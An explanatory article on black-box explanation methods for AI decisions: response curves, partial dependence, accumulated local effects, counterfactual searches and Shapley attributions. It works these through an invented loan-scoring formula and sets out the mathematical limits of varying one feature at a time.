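# Feature extrapolation: explaining an AI decision by changing its inputs, and where this helps little

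## What it means to explain a decision by changing its inputs

Feature extrapolation is a way of explaining an AI model's decision without looking inside the model. Someone changes one or more inputs, runs the model again, and uses the change in the output to explain the decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. An analyst resubmits the application with a higher income and no other changes, and the model approves it. The bank then tells the applicant that their income was too low. Most people would accept that as an explanation, but how much it explains depends on what they wanted to know and on facts about the model that the analyst may not have checked.

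The method treats a model as a function, y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ). Each x is a feature, meaning one input variable such as an income, a pixel or a word, and y is the output, such as a price, a probability, or a yes or no. A learning algorithm produces f. As *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the algorithm takes a set of past cases with known answers, plus some settings, and returns a function that fits those cases. If that function is a short linear formula, anyone can read off the weight of each feature. This isn't possible with a neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined), but anyone with access can still run the model on an input and record the output. Each run is called a query, and feature extrapolation needs only queries.

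The features have to mean something to the person who gets the explanation. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, requires this of any feature used in an explanation. An applicant can use an explanation that changes their income, but one that changes a pixel in the corner of a scan is of little use to a patient, even if the change flips the diagnosis.

The function behind a decision can be hidden or hard to read. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of this opacity: companies and states keep algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read one, and machine-learning algorithms are hard to follow because of their nature and scale. The reasons for secrecy can be legitimate. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell mention trade secrets, other people's privacy, and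 the worry that applicants would game a system if they knew its rules.

Complexity is the harder obstacle, because it remains even when the company gives outsiders access to its system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that even data experts often regard leading systems as black boxes. Even developers often find it hard to predict how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing.

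"Black box" usually describes a model too complicated for a human to interpret. In the documentation of Alibi, a software library of explanation methods, it instead describes an explanation method that doesn't need access to the model's internals. Feature extrapolation is a black-box method in Alibi's sense, and it works just as well on a model whose weights are all public. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, present the restriction to inputs and outputs partly as a concession, since outsiders often can't access the internals, and partly as an advantage, since it lets the tool work on nearly any model.

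### The name, and better-known names

"Feature extrapolation" is not an established term for this practice. *Towards Open-World Feature Extrapolation* (Wu, Yang and Yan, 2021) uses it for a different problem, in which a model must handle features that did not exist when it was trained. The literature on explanations is easier to find under four other names.

The oldest form of this approach is sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. It grew out of the design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had enough computing power to run their models many times. Engineers, hydrologists and economists use it, and Scholbeck and colleagues note that the European Union officially requires it for policy assessment. They complain that machine-learning researchers reinvented much of it without giving credit. For example, a way of splitting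 a function into simpler parts, which dates to Hoeffding in 1948, reappeared in 2001 as partial dependence, now one of the standard plots in the field. One-at-a-time variation, which changes a single feature while all others keep their values, is also an old technique of sensitivity analysis.

Practitioners call much the same activity what-if analysis. Wexler and colleagues at Google built their tool around questions such as how a higher age would affect a prediction.

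A response curve plots the model's output for one case as one feature moves through a range of values. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced such plots as individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots and showed that partial dependence is the average of the curves of many cases.

A counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome somebody wanted and gives a change of inputs that would have produced it. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. They define such an explanation as a statement that certain variables had certain values, and that other values would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they think several counterfactuals will often help a person more than just the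 smallest one.

Only one point on each response curve, the one at the person's actual value, belongs to a real case. Goldstein and colleagues call all the other points extrapolations. Many are harmless because plenty of real people resemble the altered case. Others are combinations of inputs that did not appear in the training data and, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out, will probably never occur in use. Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves are meant to avoid such combinations by adding up small output differences measured only near real data.

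Extrapolation is sometimes appropriate, though. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that unrealistic inputs mislead anyone who wants to know how a model behaves on realistic data. They add that the same inputs can be the right choice for learning how sensitive the model is outside that data.

### One decision and general behaviour

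Researchers call an answer to "Why did the model refuse me?" local and an answer to "What does the model do with income?" global. The two answers can disagree completely, even though the questions sound nearly the same.

Goldstein and colleagues used data on 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They fitted a flexible model that predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 facts about the patient. Then they switched each patient's treatment in the model and kept everything else the same. The average of the resulting curves was flat, so on average, switching the treatment did not change the predicted score.

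The individual curves crossed. The switch raised the predicted score by as much as 3 points for some patients and lowered it by as much for others, a range that the paper describes as highly clinically significant. These increases and decreases had cancelled out in the average. Married patients generally had better predicted outcomes with therapy, and unmarried patients with the drug. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

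So a patient who received the flat average as an explanation of their own prediction would have learned something false about it. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and generalise from one case to the whole model. A single response curve describes one case with its other features held fixed, and Scholbeck and colleagues stress that such a local analysis does not capture the model's aggregate behaviour. If a higher income would have changed the decision for one applicant, the same raise may not change it for another applicant with more debt.

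### The model and the world

The depression example does not by itself show that doctors should send married patients to therapy. The curves describe the fitted model, and a model can contain interactions that the underlying data do not support. Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test for this. They generated 19 plots from artificial data in which treatment did not interact with anything, hid the real plot among them, and asked whether a viewer could pick it out. A blind guess would succeed one time in twenty. In the depression data, the real plot stood out clearly. They also tested a model of wine quality whose curves for acidity diverged. There the real plot was easy to confuse with an artificial one, and they found only modest evidence that the pattern was more than a product of the fitting.

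In an extreme case, Molnar and colleagues generated 20 features and a target at random, then trained a standard model on a small sample. The model fitted the noise. SHAP, a popular attribution method that scores each feature for its share in an output, showed which features the model used. A different method, which shuffles one feature at a time and checks whether predictions on fresh data get worse, rated every feature as irrelevant. Both results were correct, because the model depended on features that were useless for predicting the target.

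If a lender used such a model, a rejected applicant could get a perfectly accurate account of which inputs mattered, but it would contain no information about who repays loans. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what determined the output, so even a worthless model can have faithful explanations. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactuals describe what a decision depends on and require no knowledge of real causes. In their example, a person trusts somebody more for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust even though the belief is unfounded.

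Explaining why a model depends on particular inputs takes further work. A Carnegie Mellon University teaching chapter on explainability gives the example of a model that treats people differently below and above the ages of 24 and 40. Changing the age in the input will find those boundaries, but explaining why they lie there may require studying the training data and the learning algorithm. Even a boundary that the data support may reflect only an association, since models of this kind exploit associations without any guarantee that they are causal (Vilone and Longo, 2020, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*).

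### Four purposes

It is therefore pointless to ask whether changing inputs "explains" a decision without saying what the explanation is for. Molnar and colleagues want analysts to state their goal in detail before they begin, and observe that analysts often don't. Vilone and Longo cite four goals from an earlier survey: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. Wachter and colleagues focus on the person affected, and want explanations to help that person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Four purposes are concrete enough to check a result against.

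Somebody who understands a model should be able to predict roughly what it will output for a new case, such as the next applicant. Some popular explanations are not designed to meet this demanding standard. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that a list of attributions does not by itself provide a way to get from an input to an output. For example, knowing that income counted for 40 per cent is not enough to predict the output at a different income. A response curve does better, at least for people who resemble the original case in everything except the varied feature.

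An auditor can test whether a model relies on a feature it should not use, such as an applicant's sex or ethnicity, by changing that feature, leaving the rest of the application alone, and seeing whether the decision changes. But a model can do without the forbidden feature if it has a proxy, which is another feature that carries information about it, as a postcode may for ethnicity. The auditor needs to know about the whole population of applicants, so one unchanged decision is very weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

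The method seems most natural for **telling a person what would change the outcome**. An applicant doesn't have to understand the model, only what to do differently, so it matters a great deal whether they can change the feature. It may be true that an applicant would have been accepted if they were ten years younger, but knowing this doesn't help them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that companies might tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

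Developers change inputs to see where a model goes wrong. Wexler and colleagues demonstrate this in their tool with a neural network and a simple linear classifier that both predict from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user picks a person on whom the models disagree, then varies that person's capital gains to see how each model responds. They had first hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool too, but it needed a trained model and a dataset, so its users were mostly people with some machine-learning experience.

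An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. The £45,000 figure may be exactly what the applicant needed, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the postcode mattered, and for a developer it is only one data point. When a company says its decisions are explainable, it is worth asking who the explanations are for and what purpose they serve.

Three questions about the method remain. How hard is it to do properly, when someone has to choose which features to change, how far, and in which combinations? How slow is it, when every change requires another query and a person has to interpret the results? And when does it explain little, even though the analyst made no mistake and every number is right?

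## The procedure, with a worked example

The procedure is easiest to follow with a model whose formula is short enough to check by hand. An invented lender scores each applicant as follows, with money in thousands:

score = 50 + (income − 40) − 2·max(0, debt − income/2) + 3·min(years in job, 5)

The model approves any applicant who scores at least 60. The score rises with income, falls with any debt above half the income, and gains three points for each year in the current job, up to five years.

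The applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 24 and two years in the job. The debt exceeds half the income by 4, which lowers the score by 8 points, and the two years add 6. The score is 50 + 0 − 8 + 6 = 48, so the lender rejects the application. The analyst who has to explain the rejection can't see the formula and can only query the model.

### Drawing a response curve

The analyst first has to choose which output to explain, the score or the final decision. The score is much more useful if the lender will release it. The decision is the same at 48 as at 59, so an analyst who sees only decisions can't tell whether a change brought the applicant closer to approval. Some models sort cases into more than two classes, and then the analyst can draw one curve per class, as *Ceteris Paribus Plots* suggests. (This textbook chapter uses the Latin for "other things equal" as its name for response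 curves.)

The analyst next chooses a feature, its range and the values to try. The chapter's recipe uses evenly spaced values from the smallest in the data to the largest, or every category for a categorical feature. The software in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, another textbook chapter, tries 101 values of a numerical feature by default. A finer grid takes more queries, but a coarse one can mislead. An analyst who tries incomes in steps of 10 finds a score of 48 at an income of 40 and 66 at 50. Trying the whole thousands in between shows that 46 is enough, so telling the applicant to earn 50 would be asking for more than necessary.

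The analyst then replaces the one value, leaves the rest of the application alone, and runs the model. In the notation of *midr* (2025), a paper on a software package for interpreting black-box models, the response curve of case i for feature j is

CPᵢⱼ(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ, xᵢ,∖ⱼ)

where xᵢ,∖ⱼ stands for all the other features of case i at their actual values. For the applicant's income, this is f(income, 24, 2). Some points on the three curves are:

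| Income | Score | Debt | Score | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 42 |
| 40 (actual) | 48 | 10 | 56 | 2 (actual) | 48 |
| 46 | 60 | 20 | 56 | 4 | 54 |
| 48 | 64 | 24 (actual) | 48 | 5 | 57 |
| 60 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 10 | 57 |

The slope of a curve shows how much each step in the input changes the score. Below an income of 48 thousand, each extra thousand adds two points, one directly and one because the lender tolerates more debt at a higher income. At 48 thousand the debt no longer exceeds half the income, so each further thousand adds only one point.

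Where a curve is flat, changing the feature doesn't change this applicant's score. Paying off debt adds two points per thousand until the debt falls to 20 thousand, and nothing after that. An analyst who tried only debts between 0 and 20 thousand would conclude that debt doesn't affect the score. Each year in the job adds three points up to the fifth, and then that curve is flat too.

Finally, the analyst looks for the point where the decision flips. The income curve crosses 60 at an income of 46. The debt curve never rises above 56 and the years curve never rises above 57, so changing either one alone cannot get the applicant the loan.

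Curves from fitted models are less tidy, and their shape depends partly on the kind of model. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* varies one day's temperature in four models that predict bicycle rentals. The linear model's curve is a straight line, the decision tree's has a single jump, and the other two rise smoothly and then flatten. So a sharp threshold in an explanation may come from how a tree splits its data rather than from an abrupt change in the world.

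*Ceteris-paribus Profiles* does the same for a 47-year-old man in first class on the Titanic, using two models of survival. His predicted chance of survival would rise substantially if he were younger than 20 under a logistic regression, but only if he were younger than about 13 under a random forest. The forest gives him a 24.6 per cent chance of survival. Moving him to second class lowers it to 5.4 per cent, and making him a member of the deck crew raises it to 45.4 per cent. These are changes between categories, which have no slope, so the analyst can only compare the results one by one.

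A curve can also be steep on one side of the actual value and nearly flat on the other. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2021) shows this for one bank customer and a variable labelled OAG_7. Raising the variable would lower the predicted probability of default slightly, but lowering it would raise that probability a lot. An analyst who tried only higher values would think the variable was nearly irrelevant.

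### What one feature at a time misses

Someone who stopped at the three curves might tell the applicant that only a higher income would get them the loan. That would be wrong. With a debt of 20 and four years in the job, the applicant scores 62, on exactly the same income as before. The analyst can find this by varying both features together. With income at 40, the scores are:

| | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
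|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 24 | 48 | 51 | 54 | 57 |
| Debt 22 | 52 | 55 | 58 | 61 |
| Debt 21 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| Debt 20 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 65 |

Within this range, varying one feature at a time covers only the top row and the left-hand column, where every decision is a rejection. All the approvals are in the interior of the table.

An analyst might have guessed this result from the scores. Cutting the debt to 20 adds 8 points and two more years add 6, which together account for the rise from 48 to 62. But adding up separate effects is only safe when the features don't interact. Raising the income to 50 adds 18 points and cutting the debt to 20 adds 8, yet doing both gives 66 rather than 74, because at an income of 50 a debt of 24 doesn't lower the score, so reducing it adds nothing.

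Four queries are enough to check two features for an interaction between two chosen values of each. If the first moves from a to a′ and the second from b to b′, the analyst computes

[f(a′, b′) − f(a, b′)] − [f(a′, b) − f(a, b)]

A result of zero means that the first change alters the score by the same amount at both values of the second feature. Raising the income from 40 to 50 adds 10 points at a debt of 20 and 18 points at a debt of 24, so the result is −8. The result for debt and years in the job is zero. But a zero applies only to the values tried. Income and debt also give zero if the income rises only to 44 and the debt falls only to 22, because the debt penalty doesn't reach its limit before both changes are complete.

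Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, propose reporting the effect of a joint change as a single number, which they call a forward marginal effect:

f(x + h) − f(x)

Here h lists the change in each feature. Owing 4 less and staying two years longer gives h = (0, −4, +2), which has an effect of +14. A plot can show changes in at most two features, but the effect can be calculated for changes in any number of them.

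Scholbeck and colleagues also want analysts to stop using derivatives for this purpose. A derivative is the slope at the applicant's actual value, and for income it is 2 points per thousand. Using that slope to predict the effect of earning 20 thousand more would give a score of 88. The model returns 76, because the slope halves partway through the increase. But the forward difference compares only the two ends of the change and doesn't show the shape in between, so Scholbeck and colleagues add a measure of how far the model departs from a straight line between those ends.

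A response curve fully describes a model with one feature. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), which explains models that predict amounts of molecules, describes such curves as a good approximation of a model's behavior near the input when there are two features, and as substantially less informative when there are many. The loan model has only three features, and its curves already don't show one route to approval.

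### Averaging over many cases

To see what the model does with income in general, the analyst can use partial dependence, the average of past applicants' response curves. Goldstein and colleagues give the formula as

f̂ₛ(xₛ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(xₛ, x꜀ᵢ)

where xₛ is the varied feature and x꜀ᵢ stands for all the other features of case i. For each value of income, the analyst gives that income to all N applicants, runs the model N times and takes the mean.

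The average curve may not match any applicant's. Suppose the only other applicant has a debt of 10 and also two years in the job. At any income above 20, half the income covers that debt, so their score rises by one point per thousand and reaches 60 at an income of 44. The first applicant's score rises by two points per thousand and reaches 60 at 46. The average of the two curves rises by 1.5 points per thousand and reaches 60 at about 45.3, which is wrong for both applicants.

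If the curves run in opposite directions, the average can lose the feature altogether, as it did with the depression patients. Goldstein and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the reason is plain. They generated 1,000 observations from

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Y therefore falls by 5 for each unit of X₂ when X₃ is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise, since −5 + 10 = 5. All three features vary evenly between −1 and 1, so each slope applies to about half the cases and the average slope is roughly zero. A standard model fitted to these data had a nearly flat partial dependence curve for X₂, even though X₂ drives most of the variation in Y. The curves for individual cases formed a clear cross.

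Real curves often start at such different heights that their shapes are hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues deal with this by subtracting each curve's value at a common starting point, so that they all begin at zero. They applied this method to a random forest that predicts median house prices in parts of Boston from facts such as the average age of the homes. The average curve for age was largely flat, but the centred curves spread apart, and interactions made a difference of up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices.

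They then plotted the slopes. Below an age of about 60, the slopes were close to zero everywhere, and above it some were positive and others negative. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested a reason, because greater age went with higher predicted prices where homes had more rooms and lower prices where they had fewer. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, its curves differ only in height, so it is worth checking the slopes before relying on the average.

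Partial dependence also assigns every income to every applicant, so the average includes unrealistic cases, as *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* warns. Averaging the scores of only those applicants who really earn about 50 would avoid this, but if people who earn more have also been in their jobs longer, the average would credit income with points that came from job tenure.

Accumulated local effects avoid both problems by averaging differences between scores. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, cut the range of the feature into intervals with endpoints z₀, z₁, …, and compute

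ĝ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ,∖ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,∖ⱼ)]

The inner sum covers only the nₖ cases whose real value lies in interval k. The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x.

The example uses two intervals of income, 40 to 50 and 50 to 60, with two past applicants in each. In the lower interval, the applicants' debts are 24 and 10. Moving their incomes from the bottom of the interval to the top adds 18 and 10 points, an average of 14. In the upper interval, the debts are 28 and 20, and the same move adds 16 and 10 points, an average of 13. The accumulated effect is therefore 14 at an income of 50 and 27 at 60. No applicant's income moved outside its original interval. Finally, Apley and Zhu shift the whole curve up or down so that it averages zero over the data.

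The choice between the two kinds of average can change the conclusion. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The partial dependence curve shows predicted rentals rising with the "feels like" temperature, even above 40°C. The accumulated curve for the same network rises until about 26°C and then falls, which agrees much better with common sense. Temperature is closely tied to other features, such as the month, but partial dependence combines hot hours with winter months.

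To apply the method to a pair of features, we average the four-query difference described earlier within each cell of a grid. In the bicycle data, Apley and Zhu found that bad weather reduces predicted rentals most during rush hours.

Accumulated effects still can't replace an applicant's own response curve. Apley and Zhu warn against reading them as the effect of moving one feature through its whole range while holding the others fixed. The 27 points above combine results from four people, none of whom went from 40 to 60.

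### Searching for the nearest approval

The analyst can also search directly for a counterfactual explanation, without drawing any curves. Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a minimisation problem:

minimise over x′, while raising λ:  λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ the altered one and y′ the output the applicant wants, in this case 60. The first term penalises missing that output and the second penalises moving far from the real application. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

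Suppose the search may change only income, and each thousand counts as one unit of distance. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for missing the target is small, and the best answer is an income of 44.75, which scores only 57.5. With λ = 1, the best answer is 45.875, which scores 59.75. Raising λ further brings the answer arbitrarily close to 46, and the analyst stops when the score is near enough to the target.

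When several features may change, the result depends on how the analyst measures distance. Is earning 3,000 more a bigger change than staying in a job for two more years? There is no neutral exchange rate between pounds and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a sensible first choice, dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

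MAD is the median absolute deviation. To compute it, the analyst finds how far each case in the data lies from the feature's median, then takes the median of those distances. Using MAD makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. The formula also tends to produce answers that change few features, which makes them easier to explain.

They showed why the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. The search looked for the nearest student with an average prediction. With plain squared distance, it returned a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. No student has a grade average of 8.4, but grades span a much smaller range of numbers than exam scores,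 so even an absurd change in grades added little to the distance. With the MAD formula, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

The search also produced fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, then keeping the result closer to the original input.

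The loan example has the same problem. Suppose first that a thousand and a year each count as one unit of distance, and that all values are whole numbers. Then seven altered applications tie for nearest, all at a distance of 5. They include an income of 43 with four years in the job, a debt of 21 with four years, and a debt of 22 with five years. An income of 46, the only answer the response curves gave, is at a distance of 6.

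Now suppose the analyst uses the MAD formula. Lenders A and B use the same scoring formula. Among lender A's past applicants, the deviations are 12 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years. Among lender B's, they are 4 for income, 8 for debt and 4 for years.

| Altered application | Score | Plain distance | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 46 | 60 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Income 44, debt 22 | 60 | 6 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
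| Income 42, 5 years | 61 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Debt 21, 4 years | 60 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Debt 20, 4 years | 62 | 6 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The nearest approval is an income of 46 at lender A, and a debt of 21 with four years in the job at lender B. Both lenders rejected the applicant using the same formula, but lender A would tell them to earn more, while lender B would tell them to owe less and stay longer in their job. Both explanations are correct. They differ because other people's incomes and debts differ between the two lenders, which did not affect how either lender scored this applicant.

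This is another reason to give the applicant several answers, which the search can supply. With a more complicated model, the search can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting values. They keep the best result and suggest that the others can serve as alternative explanations.

The distance formula also doesn't account for what a person can do. A person can add two years in a job only by waiting, and their income and debt will probably change in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They argue that an accurate causal model would be extremely difficult to build and to explain to a layperson.

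### Dividing the score among the features

An attribution instead measures how much each feature contributed to the score. This contribution only makes sense relative to some starting point. Here the starting point is a comparison applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and five years in the job, who scores 75. The rejected applicant scores 27 points less, and the attribution divides those 27 points among the three features.

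The analyst could turn one applicant into the other step by step and record the change at each step, but the order matters. Raising the debt from 20 to 24 costs nothing while the income is still 50, and 8 points once the income has fallen to 40. Shapley values, which come from game theory, settle this by averaging over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula as

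φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. In the loan example, f(S) is the score when the features in S have the rejected applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S change before feature i.

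Debt comes before income in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so its share is the average of 0 and −8, which is −4. Income gets the average of −10 and −18, which is −14. Years in the job lower the score by 9 points in any order, so their share is −9. The shares add up to −27, the total change in the score.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on this formula, starts from the model's average prediction instead of one comparison applicant. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

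These properties are attractive, but they don't make the shares a guide to action. Debt has a share of −4, yet cutting the debt to 20 would raise the applicant's score by 8. Income has the largest share, −14, but that number doesn't show that the decision flips at an income of 46.

### How much a feature can matter, and how good its value is

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, argues that attributions mix up two things that people would rather know separately. His example is a student's weighted average grade. The credits for a course determine how much it can matter, and the student's mark shows how well they did in it. The calculation includes no "influence" of the course unless someone adds a baseline, such as the average marks of other students.

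His method, contextual importance and utility, computes both quantities from the response curve. Let ymin and ymax be the lowest and highest outputs on the curve of one feature, MIN and MAX the lowest and highest outputs that the model can give at all, and y the actual output. If a higher output is better, then

importance = (ymax − ymin) / (MAX − MIN)

utility = (y − ymin) / (ymax − ymin)

To find ymin and ymax, Främling runs the model on the actual case and on copies of it with the feature set to its smallest possible value, its largest possible value, and random values in between. The result is exact if the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, as it does in the loan model.

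Suppose incomes range from 20 to 80, debts from 0 to 40 and years in the job from 0 to 10. The lender's scores then run from −30 to 105, a span of 135 points.

| Feature | Lowest and highest score on its curve | Importance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 to 96 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Debt | 16 to 56 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Years in job | 42 to 57 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

This is more helpful than a single list of shares. Income can change the score a lot and is at a middling value. Debt matters less and is already fairly favourable, so the applicant has little to gain by improving it. Years in the job could be better, but even the best value would add only 9 points.

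Främling also calculates an influence for each feature by subtracting 0.5 from its utility and multiplying the result by its importance. Debt has a positive influence of about 0.09, the largest of the three, although its Shapley share was negative. The sign depends on what the analyst compares the debt with, because the applicant owes more than the comparison applicant but much less than the worst case in the range.

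The importance figures also depend on the range chosen for each feature. Främling takes this range from the training data if nobody has set it in advance. Suppose one past applicant had a debt of 100. The debt curve then falls as low as −104 and the lender's scores as low as −150. The importance of debt rises from 0.30 to 0.63 and that of income drops from 0.65 to 0.35, so debt becomes the most important feature even though the model and the rejected application haven't changed.

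## Mathematical limits on what input changes can reveal

In the loan example, three accurate response curves did not show a route to approval because it required two changes at once. For some much simpler functions, the curves can fail to show any effect of the inputs.

A model that computes x₁·x₂ outputs 0 at the input (0, 0). Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, however large the change, so both response curves are flat. But setting both features to 1 gives an output of 1. An analyst who saw only the curves would conclude that neither feature matters, although the output depends entirely on these two.

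The function max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two numbers. At (1, 1), lowering either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1. Lowering both to 0 brings the output down to 0. Raising either input would raise the output, so an analyst who also tried higher values would at least notice that the features affect the output.

The four-query check for interactions detects both cases, giving 1 for the product and −1 for the maximum when the two features switch between 0 and 1. But it tests only the pair that the analyst picks. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and even checking every pair would miss the interaction in a product of three features at (0, 0, 0), where each check gives 0.

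### When "this feature did not matter" is false

Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. Removing the bankruptcy from the application doesn't change the decision. From this the applicant learns something useful, that clearing the bankruptcy alone wouldn't have got them the loan. But the bankruptcy still played a part, since it was enough for a rejection by itself.

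The mistake is more serious for an auditor. A model might reject everyone from one ethnic group and everyone from one postcode. If the auditor picks an applicant who belongs to both groups and changes only the ethnicity, the model still rejects the applicant. The auditor could then clear a model that rejects an entire ethnic group outright.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1", where OR gives the maximum of its yes/no inputs. Hiding either 1 alone leaves the answer at 1, so explanation methods that hid one value at a time wrongly rated both as irrelevant.

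Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy is to look at every subset of the features and use Shapley values to divide the result among the features. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four combinations give 1. Knowing that either input is 1 raises the expected output to 1. The gain is 1/4, so each input gets a share of 1/8. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and 30 features have more than a billion, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the shares from a sample.

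Neural networks can behave the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a small network with two inputs at 1, where setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Researchers call this saturation. Searching for the smallest part of the input that preserves the output doesn't solve the problem. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tried such a search on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same output. The search tended to select only one patch, so a viewer would have thought the other was irrelevant.

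A single feature can also saturate. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. The output is 1 whenever x is at least 1, so a small step from 2 in either direction changes nothing, but moving x to 0 brings the output to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes saturation to the shape of the model around the case, and concludes that any purely local method is vulnerable to it. A response curve over a wider range reveals the effect here, but not for the product at (0, 0), where changing one input alone has no effect at any range.

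### The ball in the cube

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni give a geometric argument against changing one feature at a time. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1. The possible inputs fill a square if there are two features, a cube if there are three, and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more. The analyst starts at the centre and changes a single feature from there each time. The resulting inputs are never more than half a side from the centre, so they all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube.

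In two dimensions the "ball" is a circle, which fills π/4 of the square, or 78.5 per cent. In three dimensions the ball fills π/6 of the cube, or 52.4 per cent. For any even number p of features, its share is

π^(p/2) / (2^p · (p/2)!)

With ten features, this is about 306 divided by 122,880, or 0.25 per cent. Nearly all the cube's volume lies outside the ball, towards the corners, where many features are far from their middle values at once. A corner of the ten-dimensional cube is more than three times as far from the centre as any input the analyst tried.

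In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Andrea Saltelli likens this to being totally blind to what the model does when its inputs can move freely. His example is a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. By his count, about 96% of the sensitivity analyses published in 2014 did not combine changes. He recommends spreading the queries as evenly as possible through the whole cube.

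Even 0.25 per cent is generous, since the analyst's queries all lie on ten lines, which have no volume. But an analyst can know what a model does in places they have never queried. If the features don't interact, the response curves determine the output everywhere:

f(x′) = f(x) + Σⱼ [CPⱼ(x′ⱼ) − f(x)]

Here CPⱼ is the response curve of feature j. The formula holds however much each curve bends. For someone who draws complete curves, Saltelli is therefore too strict in writing that one-at-a-time results are good only if the model is linear. The main difficulty is that the curves alone don't show whether the features interact.

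The argument is also much weaker when an analyst only wants to know how the model behaves near one case. Most of the cube consists of applications very different from the applicant's, including many that nobody would ever send. An applicant who could earn a little more or owe a little less doesn't need to know how the model would decide all of them.

If a function is smooth, changing one input at a time misses very little close to the applicant, because the function is nearly linear over a small enough region and interactions shrink faster than the changes that cause them. For example, moving both inputs of the product from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by only 0.01. The argument about volume therefore fails for a small cube around the applicant. The ball still fills only 0.25 per cent of that cube, since the share doesn't depend on size, but little is missed in the rest.

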